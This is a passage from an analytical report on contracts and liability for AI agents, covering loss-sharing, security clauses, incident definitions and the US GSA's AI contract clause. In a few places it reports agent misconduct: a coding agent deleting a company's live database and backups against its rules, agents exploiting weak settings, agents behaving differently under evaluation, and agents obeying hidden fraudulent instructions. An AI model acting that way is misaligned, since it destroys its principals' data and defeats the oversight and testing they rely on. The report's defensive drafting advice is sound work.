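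The model by De Chiara and colleagues gives this argument some support. Users who are liable for harm to third parties have the right incentives to check the AI and decide whether to act on its advice. If the developer is liable, users may follow a doubtful recommendation because the developer will pay if it is wrong, but the developer also has a reason to improve the AI. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that user liability is better only when it is essential to make users check the AI's work, and that the balance can shift towards developer liability as the technology improves.

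The approval habits of coding-agent users weaken this argument, because making users liable wouldn't stop them from tiring of approval requests. A better reason to put some of the loss on buyers is that they control the agent's permissions.

The buyer's carelessness should not be a complete defence for the vendor. Calabresi and Hirschoff describe a $100 accident that the injurer could prevent for $5 and the victim for $50. If the victim loses all compensation by failing to take the $50 precaution, the injurer may skip the $5 one and leave the victim to spend ten times as much. Similarly, a vendor whose terms require the buyer to review everything could skip a safeguard that would cost less than the buyer's review.

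### The case for sharing the loss

Several parties can usually reduce the same risk. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, which applies Shavell's work to AI agents, a party that could reduce a risk but wouldn't pay for the harm will tend to spend too little on prevention. Herbosch would let third parties claim against both the developer and the buyer. The buyer's share of the liability would grow as the buyer learned more about the agent's limits, giving the developer a reason to explain them.

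Splitting every loss by a fixed percentage is simple, but it can leave nobody with enough reason to act. In the invented example, an even split would save the vendor $37,500 a year from a check that costs $40,000, so the vendor still wouldn't build it. The vendor would have to bear more than 53% of the loss to have a financial reason to build the check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the same effect among companies that deploy AI, which spend less on checking its work when they bear a smaller share of the harm.

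Shavell's 1980 article shows that when both sides affect the risk, no split of the loss gives both the right incentive to limit their activity. Each would have to bear the whole loss, and a rule that only moves money between them can't make both do that.

Dividing losses by cause works better than a fixed percentage because each party can bear the full cost of failures it was best placed to prevent. *Delegation Rights* makes the vendor responsible when an agent exceeds its authority or fails to keep required logs, and the user responsible for fraudulent instructions or for knowingly overriding required warnings. But the cause is hard to prove. De Chiara and colleagues consider making the developer liable only if the user checked the AI's work, but note that a court would need evidence of the check.

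### Applying the arguments to three failures

Suppose a new version of the model misreads prices in Japanese yen as dollars, so the agent refunds far too much. The case for vendor liability is strongest here because the retailer couldn't have seen the flaw, while the vendor could have tested the new version before releasing it to every customer. The model provider might have been able to fix the flaw even more cheaply, but only the vendor has a contract that lets it demand this. The case for buyer liability is that the retailer could have set a daily limit on refunds and knew best how much it normally refunded in a day. A sensible division would make the vendor pay for the flaw but leave the retailer with any loss that a limit would have prevented, provided the vendor had offered one and explained why it was needed.

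The case for buyer liability is stronger when an agent has excessive permissions. If the retailer lets its agent edit every customer's account when it needs to edit only one at a time, the vendor may not know. But the vendor chooses the default settings, and most of the coding-agent users in UpGuard's sample had never added a rule forbidding anything. The vendor is therefore partly at fault if the agent has access to everything by default. *Delegation Rights* doesn't quite settle this case, because an agent with excessive permissions can do great damage without exceeding its authority, and a careless buyer hasn't knowingly overridden anything. Herbosch's approach helps more. The retailer should bear most of the loss if it widened narrow defaults after a clear explanation, and the vendor should bear most of it if the defaults were broad or the explanation was poor. If an integrator chose the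 permissions, the same test should apply to it instead of the retailer.

The third failure involves a plug-in, an add-on from another developer that gives the agent a new tool. An attacker alters the plug-in so that it sends refunds to his own account. The plug-in's developer might have been able to prevent this at the lowest cost by protecting its code, but that developer could be a single volunteer who can't pay a claim. One reason to hold the vendor liable is that a vendor with a catalogue of plug-ins can check each one once for all its customers and remove a bad one everywhere. However, a vendor liable for every plug-in might admit only those from large companies. The reason to hold the retailer liable, as the buyer, is that it decides which plug-ins it needs, and each one adds risk. The vendor could therefore bear the loss for plug-ins it has approved, and the retailer for those it finds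 elsewhere. The vendor should also share the retailer's loss if the vendor's software gave the plug-in unnecessary access to payments.

These answers differ even though the agent and the companies are the same. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) similarly argue against one liability rule for all AI. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation depending on how the AI is used and what harm it causes.

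### Selling the work instead of the software

Most vendors sell agents on the same subscription terms as other online software. These terms typically promise that the service will be available, but not that the agent will do its job correctly. Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026) proposes that vendors sell the work as a managed service instead. The vendor would run the agent itself and charge the retailer for handling refunds, much as an outsourcing company does with human staff. The contract would set measurable targets for quality and speed, with remedies if the vendor missed them. The retailer would approve which functions the vendor gave to agents.

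This arrangement would give the company responsible for the result more control over the model, the permissions and the plug-ins. The retailer would also have less need to inspect the vendor's security, because it could count wrong refunds instead. A vendor that expects to pay for wrong refunds would have a reason to fix their causes, even if the retailer never learned what they were.

Performance targets work better for frequent mistakes than for rare disasters, though. The unprotected agent in the invented example would cause its $5 million loss once every 50 years on average. It could meet a target of 99% correct refunds in all the other years, and a partial refund of the fee would cover little of the loss. The retailer would still need a higher liability cap. The retailer would also need to remain responsible for the information and instructions it gives the vendor, or it would have less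 reason to get them right.

If a vendor won't agree to run the service, Faegre Drinker recommends adding targets for error rates, accuracy and turnaround time to the subscription, along with detailed audits and live monitoring of the agent. If those targets are hard to measure, the parties could compare the retailer's spending with its past costs to see whether the agent saves money. That comparison has to include the time staff spend reviewing the agent's work, and it doesn't show whether the refunds were correct.

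## Writing security requirements into a contract

To create a security duty that someone can check, a contract has to name the company that must act, the action, the deadline and the record that will prove it was done. Without these details, the contract may change nothing, even if the companies agree on who should carry the risk. For example, "The vendor will keep the agent secure" is only an aim. If a retailer's agent issued wrong refunds over a weekend, the retailer and the vendor could argue for months over whether the vendor had met that aim.

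Few buyers can rewrite a large provider's terms. Lander & Rogers' *Agentic AI contracts* points out that buyers have a better chance with the smaller developers that build or customise agents.

### Promises about results and promises about process

A vendor can promise a result, such as "The agent will take no unauthorised action", or a process, such as "The agent's credentials will work only in the order system". Buyers tend to prefer promises about results because they care about losses rather than settings. Such promises also let the vendor, which knows its product best, choose the method.

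Vendors resist blanket liability for how an agent does its work because they would have to pay for every mistake, however careful they had been. Lander & Rogers compares this with ordinary security, where no supplier guarantees against every break-in, but many promise specific protections such as a second login step. The firm expects vendors to refuse blanket liability, though they may accept liability for failing to monitor or test the agent or keep recent backups.

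Mayer Brown expects integrators to refuse broad guarantees too, unless the contract lists the assumptions and exceptions. The firm would let an integrator rely on an exception only if the integrator reported the problem promptly, limited the damage where reasonable and showed that the problem caused the failure.

A vendor can keep every promise about process while its agent still wipes the retailer's order records, leaving the retailer with no claim under those clauses. A sensible compromise is to ask for promises about results wherever ordinary software decides the outcome. For example, a vendor can promise that the agent will never connect to an unlisted address, because a properly built gateway blocks that address whatever the model attempts. Promising that the model will never misread a complaint would not be safe for the vendor.

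National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) recommends asking the vendor to warrant that the model's outputs are accurate and, if possible, to indemnify the buyer for inaccurate ones. Many vendors will probably refuse. If a vendor refuses the indemnity, the article suggests using that refusal to negotiate for error detection or human review instead.

### Scope of the agent's authority

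The buyer knows which decisions it wants to hand over, so it has to write the clause that sets out what the agent may do. Mayer Brown advises starting with the business process and describing which tasks the agent will take over, which decisions it may make and where a person must still review the work. The integrator or vendor then turns that description into permissions.

The clause is ineffective if the contract defines the agent's purpose too broadly. If the contract allows the agent to "resolve customer complaints", the vendor can argue that the agent had authority to refund everyone. A list of permitted actions is safer, because anything missing from the list is forbidden. Lander & Rogers also recommends a list of prohibited actions, including deleting data and changing security settings or audit logs. No such list can cover everything an agent might try, but testers can use it to decide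 what to attempt.

The list and the test results are the evidence for this clause. The clause commonly fails because the limits exist only as instructions to the model. In April 2026 the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, said that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and its backups. Nobody had requested or approved the deletion, and the agent's operating rules forbade it. PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old copy and rebuild the rest from sources such as emails and calendars.

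### Containment and least privilege

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. The retailer or its integrator usually issues the credentials, while the vendor runs the environment in which the agent works, so each has to perform part of this clause. A weak version might read:

> The vendor will use industry-standard measures to secure the agent and will limit its access to what it needs.

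A stronger version might read:

> The agent will use only credentials that the retailer has issued to it alone, and each will expire within one hour. The credentials will let it read orders and issue refunds in the systems listed in Schedule A, up to $200 an order and $5,000 a day. The vendor will send all the agent's network traffic through a gateway that blocks every address not listed in Schedule B. The agent will not be able to change these limits, and neither company will loosen them without the other's written consent. The vendor will test the limits before launch, every month and after any change to the model or its tools, and will send the retailer the results within two working days. If a test fails, the vendor will suspend the agent until it has fixed the fault.

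The strong version replaces "industry-standard measures" and "what it needs" because experts could disagree about what they mean. It gives the agent its own credentials because a log may otherwise show only that an employee's account made a change. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* notes that such a log can't show whether the employee or the agent acted. The one-hour expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen key.

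The daily limit matters as much as the limit per order. With only the per-order limit, the agent could still send 2,000 refunds of $200 each, costing the retailer $400,000. The daily limit would cap the loss over a weekend at $10,000.

The gateway works from a list of allowed addresses, so nobody has to predict every dangerous one. It also sits outside the model, in line with one of the ten design principles for agent identity that NIST published in October 2026, which is to keep what an agent is allowed to do separate from what it decides to try. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* quotes NIST's view that "guardrails alone are insufficient". If the retailer's payment system can't enforce a refund limit for one user, the integrator will have to put a small program in front of it that rejects refunds above the limit.

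Neither company can loosen the limits alone, so the vendor can't widen access to make the agent faster, and the retailer can't widen it and then blame the vendor. The retailer can enforce the test dates before any loss occurs, and the last sentence specifies what happens after a failed test.

The retailer can check its part of the clause by exporting the agent's permissions from its own systems. It can check the vendor's part by asking for a record of the gateway blocking a test connection.

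The usual mistake is to grant an agent broad access at the start and never review it. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent and, because of that broad access, can change contracts and approve payments.

Even tight limits need repeated testing. In NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the three US agencies tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit weak settings frequently. They wrote mainly for companies that train and test very capable agents, but say the practices may also suit buyers. (US agencies now write "super intelligence" for AI under a recent executive order, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.)

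### Human approval for named actions

The retailer has to provide people to approve the agent's actions, and the vendor has to build a prompt that shows them what they are approving. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends requiring approval where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as deleting critical records. It also says that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. The retailer's list might include refunds above $200, changes to a customer's bank details and any request to delete logs.

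Approval is a stronger control if the agent cannot act without it. The payment system could refuse a $900 refund until a named employee approves it, then issue a credential that works only for that refund. The approval limit should apply to the total refunded on an order, or the agent could split $900 into five payments of $180.

A log of who approved what, when and on what information proves that approval took place, but not that anyone thought about it. The retailer can test whether employees are checking requests by occasionally inserting an obviously wrong refund and counting how many employees reject it, much as Anthropic did with its paid testers. If the rejection rate falls, the contract could require fewer prompts or more reviewers.

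The best-known weakness of this clause is that reviewers get tired. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese trade article, NIST pointed to an alternative in August 2026: a "flight plan" that people approve in advance and that limits what the agent may do. Approval can also be the wrong control. Mayer Brown gives the example of security software that has to stop an attack faster than anyone could review the software's response.

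An approval clause can also cause the retailer to lose its claim. If one of its employees clicked "approve", the vendor may argue that the loss resulted from the retailer's own decision. National Law Review therefore advises the parties to agree in advance how human review affects the vendor's liability. They could agree, for example, that approval doesn't excuse the vendor if the prompt showed the wrong amount.

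### Logs and their retention

The vendor usually has to keep the logs because it runs the software that produces them, although the retailer's payment and order systems can keep a separate record. Mayer Brown lists what the buyer should be able to obtain, including the agent's actions, tool use, instructions and exact model version. The contract should also set the format, delivery method and retention period for the logs, including for some time after the contract ends. If the vendor deletes logs after 30 days, they may be gone by the time the retailer discovers the wrong refunds at the end of the quarter.

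The agent must not be able to alter its own record. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends isolating agents so that they can't write to the logs. A tester can check this by telling the agent to delete an entry, and the retailer can compare a sample of logged refunds with its own payment records to see whether any are missing.

Lander & Rogers wants logs to include the agent's reasoning steps. Those steps can mislead an investigator, so the contract should treat the record of actions as the main evidence. Logs of long reasoning chains are also large and repetitive, and logs of complaints contain personal data that the retailer has to protect. The parties might therefore keep records of actions for several years and full conversations for a few months.

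### Notice of changes to the model

Only the model provider knows in advance when it will change the model, so the vendor can pass on only what it learns. The vendor controls the agent's instructions, tools and default permissions, so it can promise longer notice of changes to those. The retailer should also have to give notice when it connects a new database.

Contracts often say that "the vendor will give notice of material changes", but this wording is poor because it lets the vendor decide what is material. A better clause requires notice of any new model version, new instructions, added tool, wider permission or weaker safeguard. Anthropic's switch to auto mode in Claude Code, for example, changed how the product protected users without requiring a new model. Lander & Rogers recommends treating the agent's list of tools and permissions like any other controlled security setting, with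 written consent for changes and a duty to reverse any that the buyer did not approve.

The model version in each log entry shows whether the vendor gave notice in time. The duty to reverse a change is harder to meet, since a vendor can't restore a model that the provider has withdrawn. The contract could instead require the vendor to suspend the affected function or reduce the agent's permissions until the new model has passed the tests.

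### Suppliers and plug-ins

The vendor chooses most of the agent's components, so it is best placed to check them. National Law Review recommends that buyers get the right to approve the vendor's important suppliers and hold the vendor responsible for what those suppliers do. It also recommends removing any disclaimer that covers other companies' components.

Giving the buyer a right to approve every tool could slow the vendor's work badly. Mayer Brown suggests letting an integrator choose freely among tools that the contract lists, that the buyer already uses or that meet agreed security rules. Any other tool would need the buyer's approval within a fixed time.

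The evidence is a current list of components and versions that matches what the agent runs. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends limiting agents to an approved list of tools and versions, and warns that attackers publish malicious tools under names that resemble real ones. A list the vendor drew up at signing won't include packages the agent downloads later, so the software also has to block unlisted tools.

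Vendors often can't flow their customers' terms down to the model provider. Lander & Rogers doubts that small developers can impose such terms on large AI companies. A retailer that insists on flow-down may get a promise the vendor can't keep. It would do better to ask which duties the model provider has accepted and make the vendor responsible for the rest, if the vendor can afford the liability.

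### Incidents with and without an attacker

Many contracts define a security incident as unauthorised access to data. An agent that issues refunds has authorised access to customer data, so under that definition its vendor might not have to report that the agent had wrongly refunded every customer. Mayer Brown's *Key Cybersecurity Contract Provisions For Securing Agentic AI* (2026) notes that agents make it unclear whether an event is a security incident, a product defect or a limit of the technology.

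The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA offer one solution by defining a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the operator's policies or controls. Examples include making unauthorised payments and exploiting a weakness that someone created by mistake. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cyber incident.

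The agencies' definition is too narrow to use on its own in a contract. It doesn't cover fraud in which an agent obeys a fraudster's hidden instructions, because it treats that agent as "instructed". It also depends on the operator's own policies, and Andrew, the Australian gym member, may never have set one on other people's bookings. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed.

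A contract could combine the two ideas and leave out the cause:

> An incident is any event in which the agent acts outside Schedule A, gets around a limit, breaks the retailer's written rules on refunds or data, or causes loss to someone outside this contract. It is an incident whether the cause was an attack, a configuration mistake or the agent's own behaviour, and even if the agent's credentials allowed the action.

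The contract should require the vendor to report an incident whatever its cause, because the cause may not be known when the notice is due. Mayer Brown warns that organisations may struggle to tell an attack from a configuration error or the model's own behaviour. A vendor that has to report only attacks can delay notice until it has finished investigating.

This definition also covers a single wrong refund of $5, so the parties need a threshold for urgent notice. They might require notice within 24 hours of any incident that costs more than $1,000, exposes personal data or affects an outsider, and put the rest in a monthly report. That report could also include near-misses, such as repeated attempts to reach a blocked address. NIST, NSA and CISA define near-misses separately because these events can reveal weak controls before anyone suffers a loss.

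Each company should have to notify the other of incidents, since the retailer will often hear of a problem first from its customers. The agencies also recommend a channel through which affected outsiders can report incidents. The man who receives someone else's parcels could use it to alert the retailer, provided he could find it. The 24 hours should start when a company first suspects an incident, because a company that has to report only confirmed incidents can delay confirming them. The time of the first alert in either company's records shows when the 24 hours began.

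### Audit and testing

The vendor can test the agent before release, but the retailer should test it again with its own refund rules and systems. Lander & Rogers recommends making acceptance conditional on "negative testing", in which testers try to make the agent do things it must refuse. National Law Review also recommends giving the buyer a right to simulate attacks, and running a pilot on safe data before the agent goes live.

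One successful test proves little, because a model's actions vary. Mayer Brown suggests requiring a minimum score on an agreed set of test cases. The more cases the agent passes without a failure, the lower the failure rate the vendor can claim. An agent that wrongly obeys 1% of hidden instructions would still pass 300 independent tests in a row about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Passing all 300 therefore supports, with 95% confidence, a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. To support a claim of below 0.1%, the vendor would need about 3,000 passes in a row.

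These figures are reliable only if the tests resemble real use. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that small changes in wording can affect the results and that some agents behave differently when they are being evaluated. The retailer should therefore also check a random sample of real refunds. Hard limits are much easier to verify. If the gateway blocks one unlisted address, it will probably block the others, because it applies the same rule to all.

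An audit right often covers only an annual questionnaire. To be useful, it should also cover raw test results, current settings and a further inspection after any serious incident. The vendor may reasonably refuse to let each customer inspect its systems, and could instead offer an independent auditor's report or a certificate, provided it covers the agent and not just the vendor's offices and servers.

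### Suspension

Either company may need to stop the agent quickly. The retailer's surest method is to revoke the credentials it issued, because it can do so without waiting for the vendor. The vendor can stop the software, including for other customers affected by the same fault. Mayer Brown advises naming in advance who can suspend an agent, reduce its authority or return it to an earlier release.

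The companies can hold a timed drill to prove that suspension works. They should check that every copy of the agent stops, along with any smaller agents it has started, and that queued refunds don't go out. They also need staff who can handle complaints while the agent is suspended, or the retailer may hesitate to suspend it.

The contract can also discourage the retailer from suspending the agent. If the retailer must keep paying fees during a suspension, or risks a claim for stopping the agent without good cause, its manager may wait for proof while the losses grow. The clause should allow suspension on reasonable suspicion and pause the fees if the vendor turns out to be at fault.

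According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies advise operators who suspend a system to preserve the evidence investigators will need. Before restarting it, operators should confirm that monitoring, logging, network limits and the shutdown mechanism all work.

### Remedies that work together

A separate, higher cap for certain breaches, often called a super cap, works best alongside an indemnity and a right to terminate.

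Suppose the retailer pays $60,000 a year and the vendor breaks the containment clause. The agent sends out $400,000 in wrong refunds and exposes personal data, and customers bring valid claims for another $700,000. If the vendor can pay and no other exclusion applies, the result depends on the terms:

| Terms | Vendor pays | Retailer bears |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cap of $60,000 on everything | $60,000 | $1,040,000 |
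| Super cap of $600,000 for containment breaches, no indemnity | $600,000 | $500,000 |
| Same super cap, with an indemnity that counts towards it | $600,000 | $500,000 |
| Ordinary cap, with an uncapped indemnity for customers' claims | $760,000 | $340,000 |
| Super cap, with an uncapped indemnity for customers' claims | $1,100,000 | $0 |

An indemnity that counts toward the liability cap adds no money in this case. National Law Review argues that indemnities should be uncapped, because otherwise the buyer would have to pay the rest of a third party's damages for the vendor's failure. An uncapped indemnity could bankrupt a small vendor, so the article suggests super caps, which are higher limits for specific liabilities, and would also require insurance. The cap should be based on the possible loss and on how much liability would make the safeguard worth building for the vendor, rather than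 on a customary multiple of the fee.

A super cap that covers only "data breaches" would leave the $400,000 in wrong refunds under the ordinary cap, so it should name the clauses whose breach triggers it, such as containment, approval and incident notice. The contract should also list wrong payments and the cost of restoring data as recoverable losses, so the vendor can't argue that they are indirect. An indemnity covers only claims that outsiders can bring, so it doesn't compensate someone whose loss the law doesn't recognise.

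A right to terminate is useful even before any loss occurs. The contract could let the retailer leave if the vendor fails the same containment test twice, hides a model change or reports an incident late. Lesser failures could lead to a fee reduction, closer monitoring or a return to the previous version. But a retailer that can't handle refunds without the agent won't use its right to leave. Mayer Brown recommends agreeing at signing that the buyer will receive the agent's settings, instructions, logs and test cases, along with help during the transition. The retailer should keep its claims for earlier breaches after the contract ends.

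### Standards a contract can cite

Contract drafters can take controls from public documents rather than write their own. Most official work on agents is voluntary, but Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that NIST's frameworks frequently influence regulators' expectations and purchasing standards. Government buyers such as the US General Services Administration may write their own clauses.

The May 2026 guidance from CISA and its partners in the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance, published by the Australian Signals Directorate, contains the most controls that a buyer can test. A tester can check whether an agent can change its own privileges, use an unlisted tool or make a privileged request without fresh authentication. Other recommendations, such as improving staff's understanding of AI, are too general to enforce.

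A promise to "comply with the guidance" would be a poor clause. Some of the guidance's practices are for developers and others for operators, so the contract would leave unclear who had to do what. The guidance also limits agents to low-risk tasks, and the retailer's refund agent might breach that limit from its first day in use. The parties should copy the controls they want into a schedule and name the company responsible for each.

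NIST's work on agent standards is less complete. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a NIST concept paper, consists mostly of questions, such as how organisations should issue and revoke agents' credentials. It drew more than 600 responses, which helped shape the ten principles of October. Several of those principles could become tests, including temporary access and records that reveal tampering. According to Biometric Update, NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. A vendor that warrants full compliance may therefore be promising something it can't deliver. A detailed practice guide is still to come.

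*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general security framework to AI. It offers considerations and priorities instead of particular requirements, as Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026) points out. For example, it advises teams to understand which business outcomes rely on AI, which is good advice but hard to test. The profile is still a preliminary draft, and NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page lists it as under review. But it could matter in court, because regulators and claimants may use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care, according to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*.

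The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* (2025) lists ten risks identified by an open community of security specialists. One entry, "rogue agents", covers hijacked or misaligned agents that do harm while appearing legitimate, such as a cost-cutting agent that deletes backups. The security company Aikido summarises the safeguards suggested for this risk as strict governance, sandboxing, monitoring and a kill switch. Mayer Brown names the OWASP list and the NIST profile as frameworks that a contract might apply. Since a vendor can't "comply" with a list of risks, it can instead promise to test the agent against all ten before each release and give the buyer the results.

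The European standard ETSI EN 304 223 may be easier to cite because, according to New Business, it sets baseline security requirements for AI systems, including agents.

### Controls that go out of date

A contract may last three years, while the model inside the agent may change every few months. A control fixed in the contract can become useless, or even harmful if it forces the vendor to keep an old safeguard instead of a better one. Mayer Brown warns integrators' customers against locking in the architecture that exists at signing. The risk is greatest for controls that depend on how a model behaves, such as a particular filter for hidden instructions. A refund limit of $5,000 a day stays useful longer because it is the same limit however capable the model becomes.

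The parties can avoid this problem by keeping the duties in the main contract and putting the technical details in schedules that they can update. This is better than vague wording such as "appropriate security at all times", which also avoids the problem but which nobody can check. National Law Review recommends a process for revising the agreement after major model changes, and a new risk review at least once a year. The old limits should stay in force until both companies sign the new ones, or the vendor could weaken a control by delaying the negotiations.

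The parties can also agree to let the vendor replace a named safeguard with another that performs at least as well on the same tests, after showing the retailer the results. In an emergency, the retailer should be able to tighten the limits without the vendor's agreement, since there may not be time to negotiate. The contract should excuse the vendor from any speed targets that the tighter limits make impossible, and specify who pays for permanent changes.

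Citations to standards also go out of date. If a contract refers to a standard "as amended from time to time", an outside body can change the vendor's duties without either party's agreement. If it refers only to the current version, the vendor can ignore later improvements. The contract could set a dated version as the minimum and give the parties 90 days to decide whether to adopt each new one. It should also give the document's number, because titles change. For example, NIST now calls its Cyber AI Profile the Cyber SI Profile, although the draft still has the old name.

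## Security requirements in government purchasing

Most companies can't get a large AI vendor to accept terms like these. A government has a better chance, because it buys on a huge scale and can refuse to buy from vendors that reject its terms. The main example for AI agents is clause 552.239-7001 of the US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the federal government. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It gives agencies ways to see what an agent has done, stop it and protect the data they put into it, but does much less to limit what the agent can do.

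### How one purchaser sets terms for many vendors

GSA runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of products with pre-negotiated terms. In August 2025 it added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reported that state and local governments can also buy these products through the catalogue. A vendor that refuses GSA's clause risks losing this whole market, and one that accepts knows that its rivals on the schedule face the same terms. The retailer lacks this leverage because a vendor that turns it down loses only one customer.

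GSA can also change existing catalogue contracts through a "mass modification" sent to all vendors that hold one. In the spring, the law firm Bradley (2026) advised vendors to use the 60 days before acceptance to negotiate exceptions, because those who accepted without negotiating had probably given up the chance. GSA planned to add the final clause to the schedule on 6 November, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

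The clause is a class deviation, a change that GSA's staff must apply ahead of formal rulemaking. Koses (2026), in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, states that such changes apply to every new request for bids from the effective date. A contracting officer, the official who manages a contract for the government, may also add them to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration", meaning the government must give the vendor something in return. A deviation lasts until GSA withdraws it or adopts it as a regulation after public comment, so vendors will have another opportunity to ask for changes.

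### From the March draft to the October clause

GSA's draft clause *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026) covered every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" and prohibited any AI component that a foreign company had made or controlled. It made the contractor responsible for ensuring that any company that supplied or ran the AI followed the clause. An agent had to summarise its intermediate steps, give reasons for choosing one model over another and link to every source it had used. Agencies and vendors could agree to change the paragraphs on data, privacy and model updates, but not those on human oversight, incident reporting or testing.

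The Coalition for Government Procurement, a vendors' trade association, warned in its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that burdensome terms would drive suppliers out of the federal market. GSA published a revision on 17 June and took comments until 3 August (GSA, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). The revision covered only large language models (LLMs) that process government data. It replaced the ban on foreign AI with a preference for American models and, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), required the government to give a vendor written notice and time to fix a breach before terminating for cause.

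The June version also created a new problem for vendors by sorting their suppliers into developers, operators, integrators and service providers, with separate flow-down terms for each. Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026) pointed out that these duties would reach companies that might have no part in the government contract. The software industry's main trade association argued in *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026) that service providers would probably be unable to comply. PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who publish a model's parameters for anyone to download and may not know that a contractor is using their model.

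GSA issued the final clause on 28 September.

| Subject | March draft | June revision | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All AI capabilities | LLMs that process government data, with exceptions for common commercial products and incidental use | Products with an LLM as a material feature, if government data goes directly into the LLM or comes out of it |
| Foreign AI | Prohibited, including components | Preference for American LLMs | Preference for American LLMs, with some flow-down exceptions for open models |
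| Suppliers | Contractor answers for all AI service providers | Separate duties for four kinds of supplier | Duties pass to suppliers that handle government data |
| Incidents to report within 72 hours | Any confirmed or suspected incident | Any incident affecting a company that handles government data | Incidents affecting the contract's LLM that may affect government data |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
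| Decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, with no stated limit | Capped | Up to 25% of the affected order |

Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and made several changes in response. Some of the changes probably came from specific comments. GSA adopted a rule close to the position of Bruce Andrews of Nvidia, who had written that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The final clause also protects records that reveal how the government works, and its wording resembles a suggestion from Jessica Tillipman, a procurement specialist at George Washington University.

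Most of the changes favoured vendors, but GSA kept the clause's priority over vendors' own terms and broadened its right to suspend an LLM. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, found that some commenters were relieved by the final version but still worried about how it would work in practice.

### What a vendor now owes for an agent

Suppose the retailer's vendor also sells its agent to a federal agency, which uses it to refund fees for cancelled permits. The clause would apply because Wiley's alert lists agentic systems among the products the clause covers, and the agency would be entering applicants' details into the model.

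According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the LLM must give the agency "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability" for the contracted use. If it reasons, retrieves documents or takes actions between the request and the result, it must also provide a summary of the steps it records. The agency must be able to read this summary through a documented software interface that also gives access to an audit trail, and on screen if the product has a screen.

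The duty to summarise "recorded" steps is narrower than the March version. It sensibly doesn't require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning, since such explanations are unreliable. But a vendor whose agent records little may have little to summarise, so the agency should list in its order what the agent must record. *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), from the same trade association under its new name, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, explains that vendors had resisted a broader duty because companies that build on somebody else's model can't force the model provider to disclose the intermediate steps.

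The vendor must report a material breach of the clause within 72 hours of actually knowing about it. It also has 72 hours from discovery to report a security incident that may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data, and must then send daily updates until it has resolved the incident. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) adds that the vendor must preserve the evidence for 90 days. Vendors whose cloud services are approved under FedRAMP, the federal cloud security programme, can often use the reports they already file there.

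These deadlines suit data theft better than an agent's own mistakes. If an agent sends out 2,000 permit refunds that were not owed, the agency could argue that the agent has corrupted the payment records. The vendor could reply that the records correctly show the payments made. If so, the vendor might have no duty to report the refunds within 72 hours unless the order defined "incident" more broadly.

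The requirements for notice of changes are stronger. The vendor must give 30 days' written warning before it adds or replaces an LLM. If the model provider retires a model, the vendor must tell the agency within five business days of the provider's notice. The vendor also has seven days to report a material change that weakens safeguards or makes the model's output less reliable. A change like Claude Code's switch to auto mode might not count as weakening safeguards, because Anthropic would argue that it had strengthened them.

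The clause requires logical segregation of data, so different customers' data may be stored on the same machines as long as software keeps it separate. Government data must generally stay on premises agreed by the parties or in FedRAMP-approved cloud services. The vendor can't train models on this data without express permission. When the contract ends, the vendor must delete the data, any backups and any version of the model it adapted for the agency. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) also mentions encrypted transmission and audit logging.

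According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the final definition of the model's data outputs leaves out metadata and logs. The government owns its data but may not own the logs of what the agent did with it, so the agency should save its own copies.

### Suppliers and vendors' own terms

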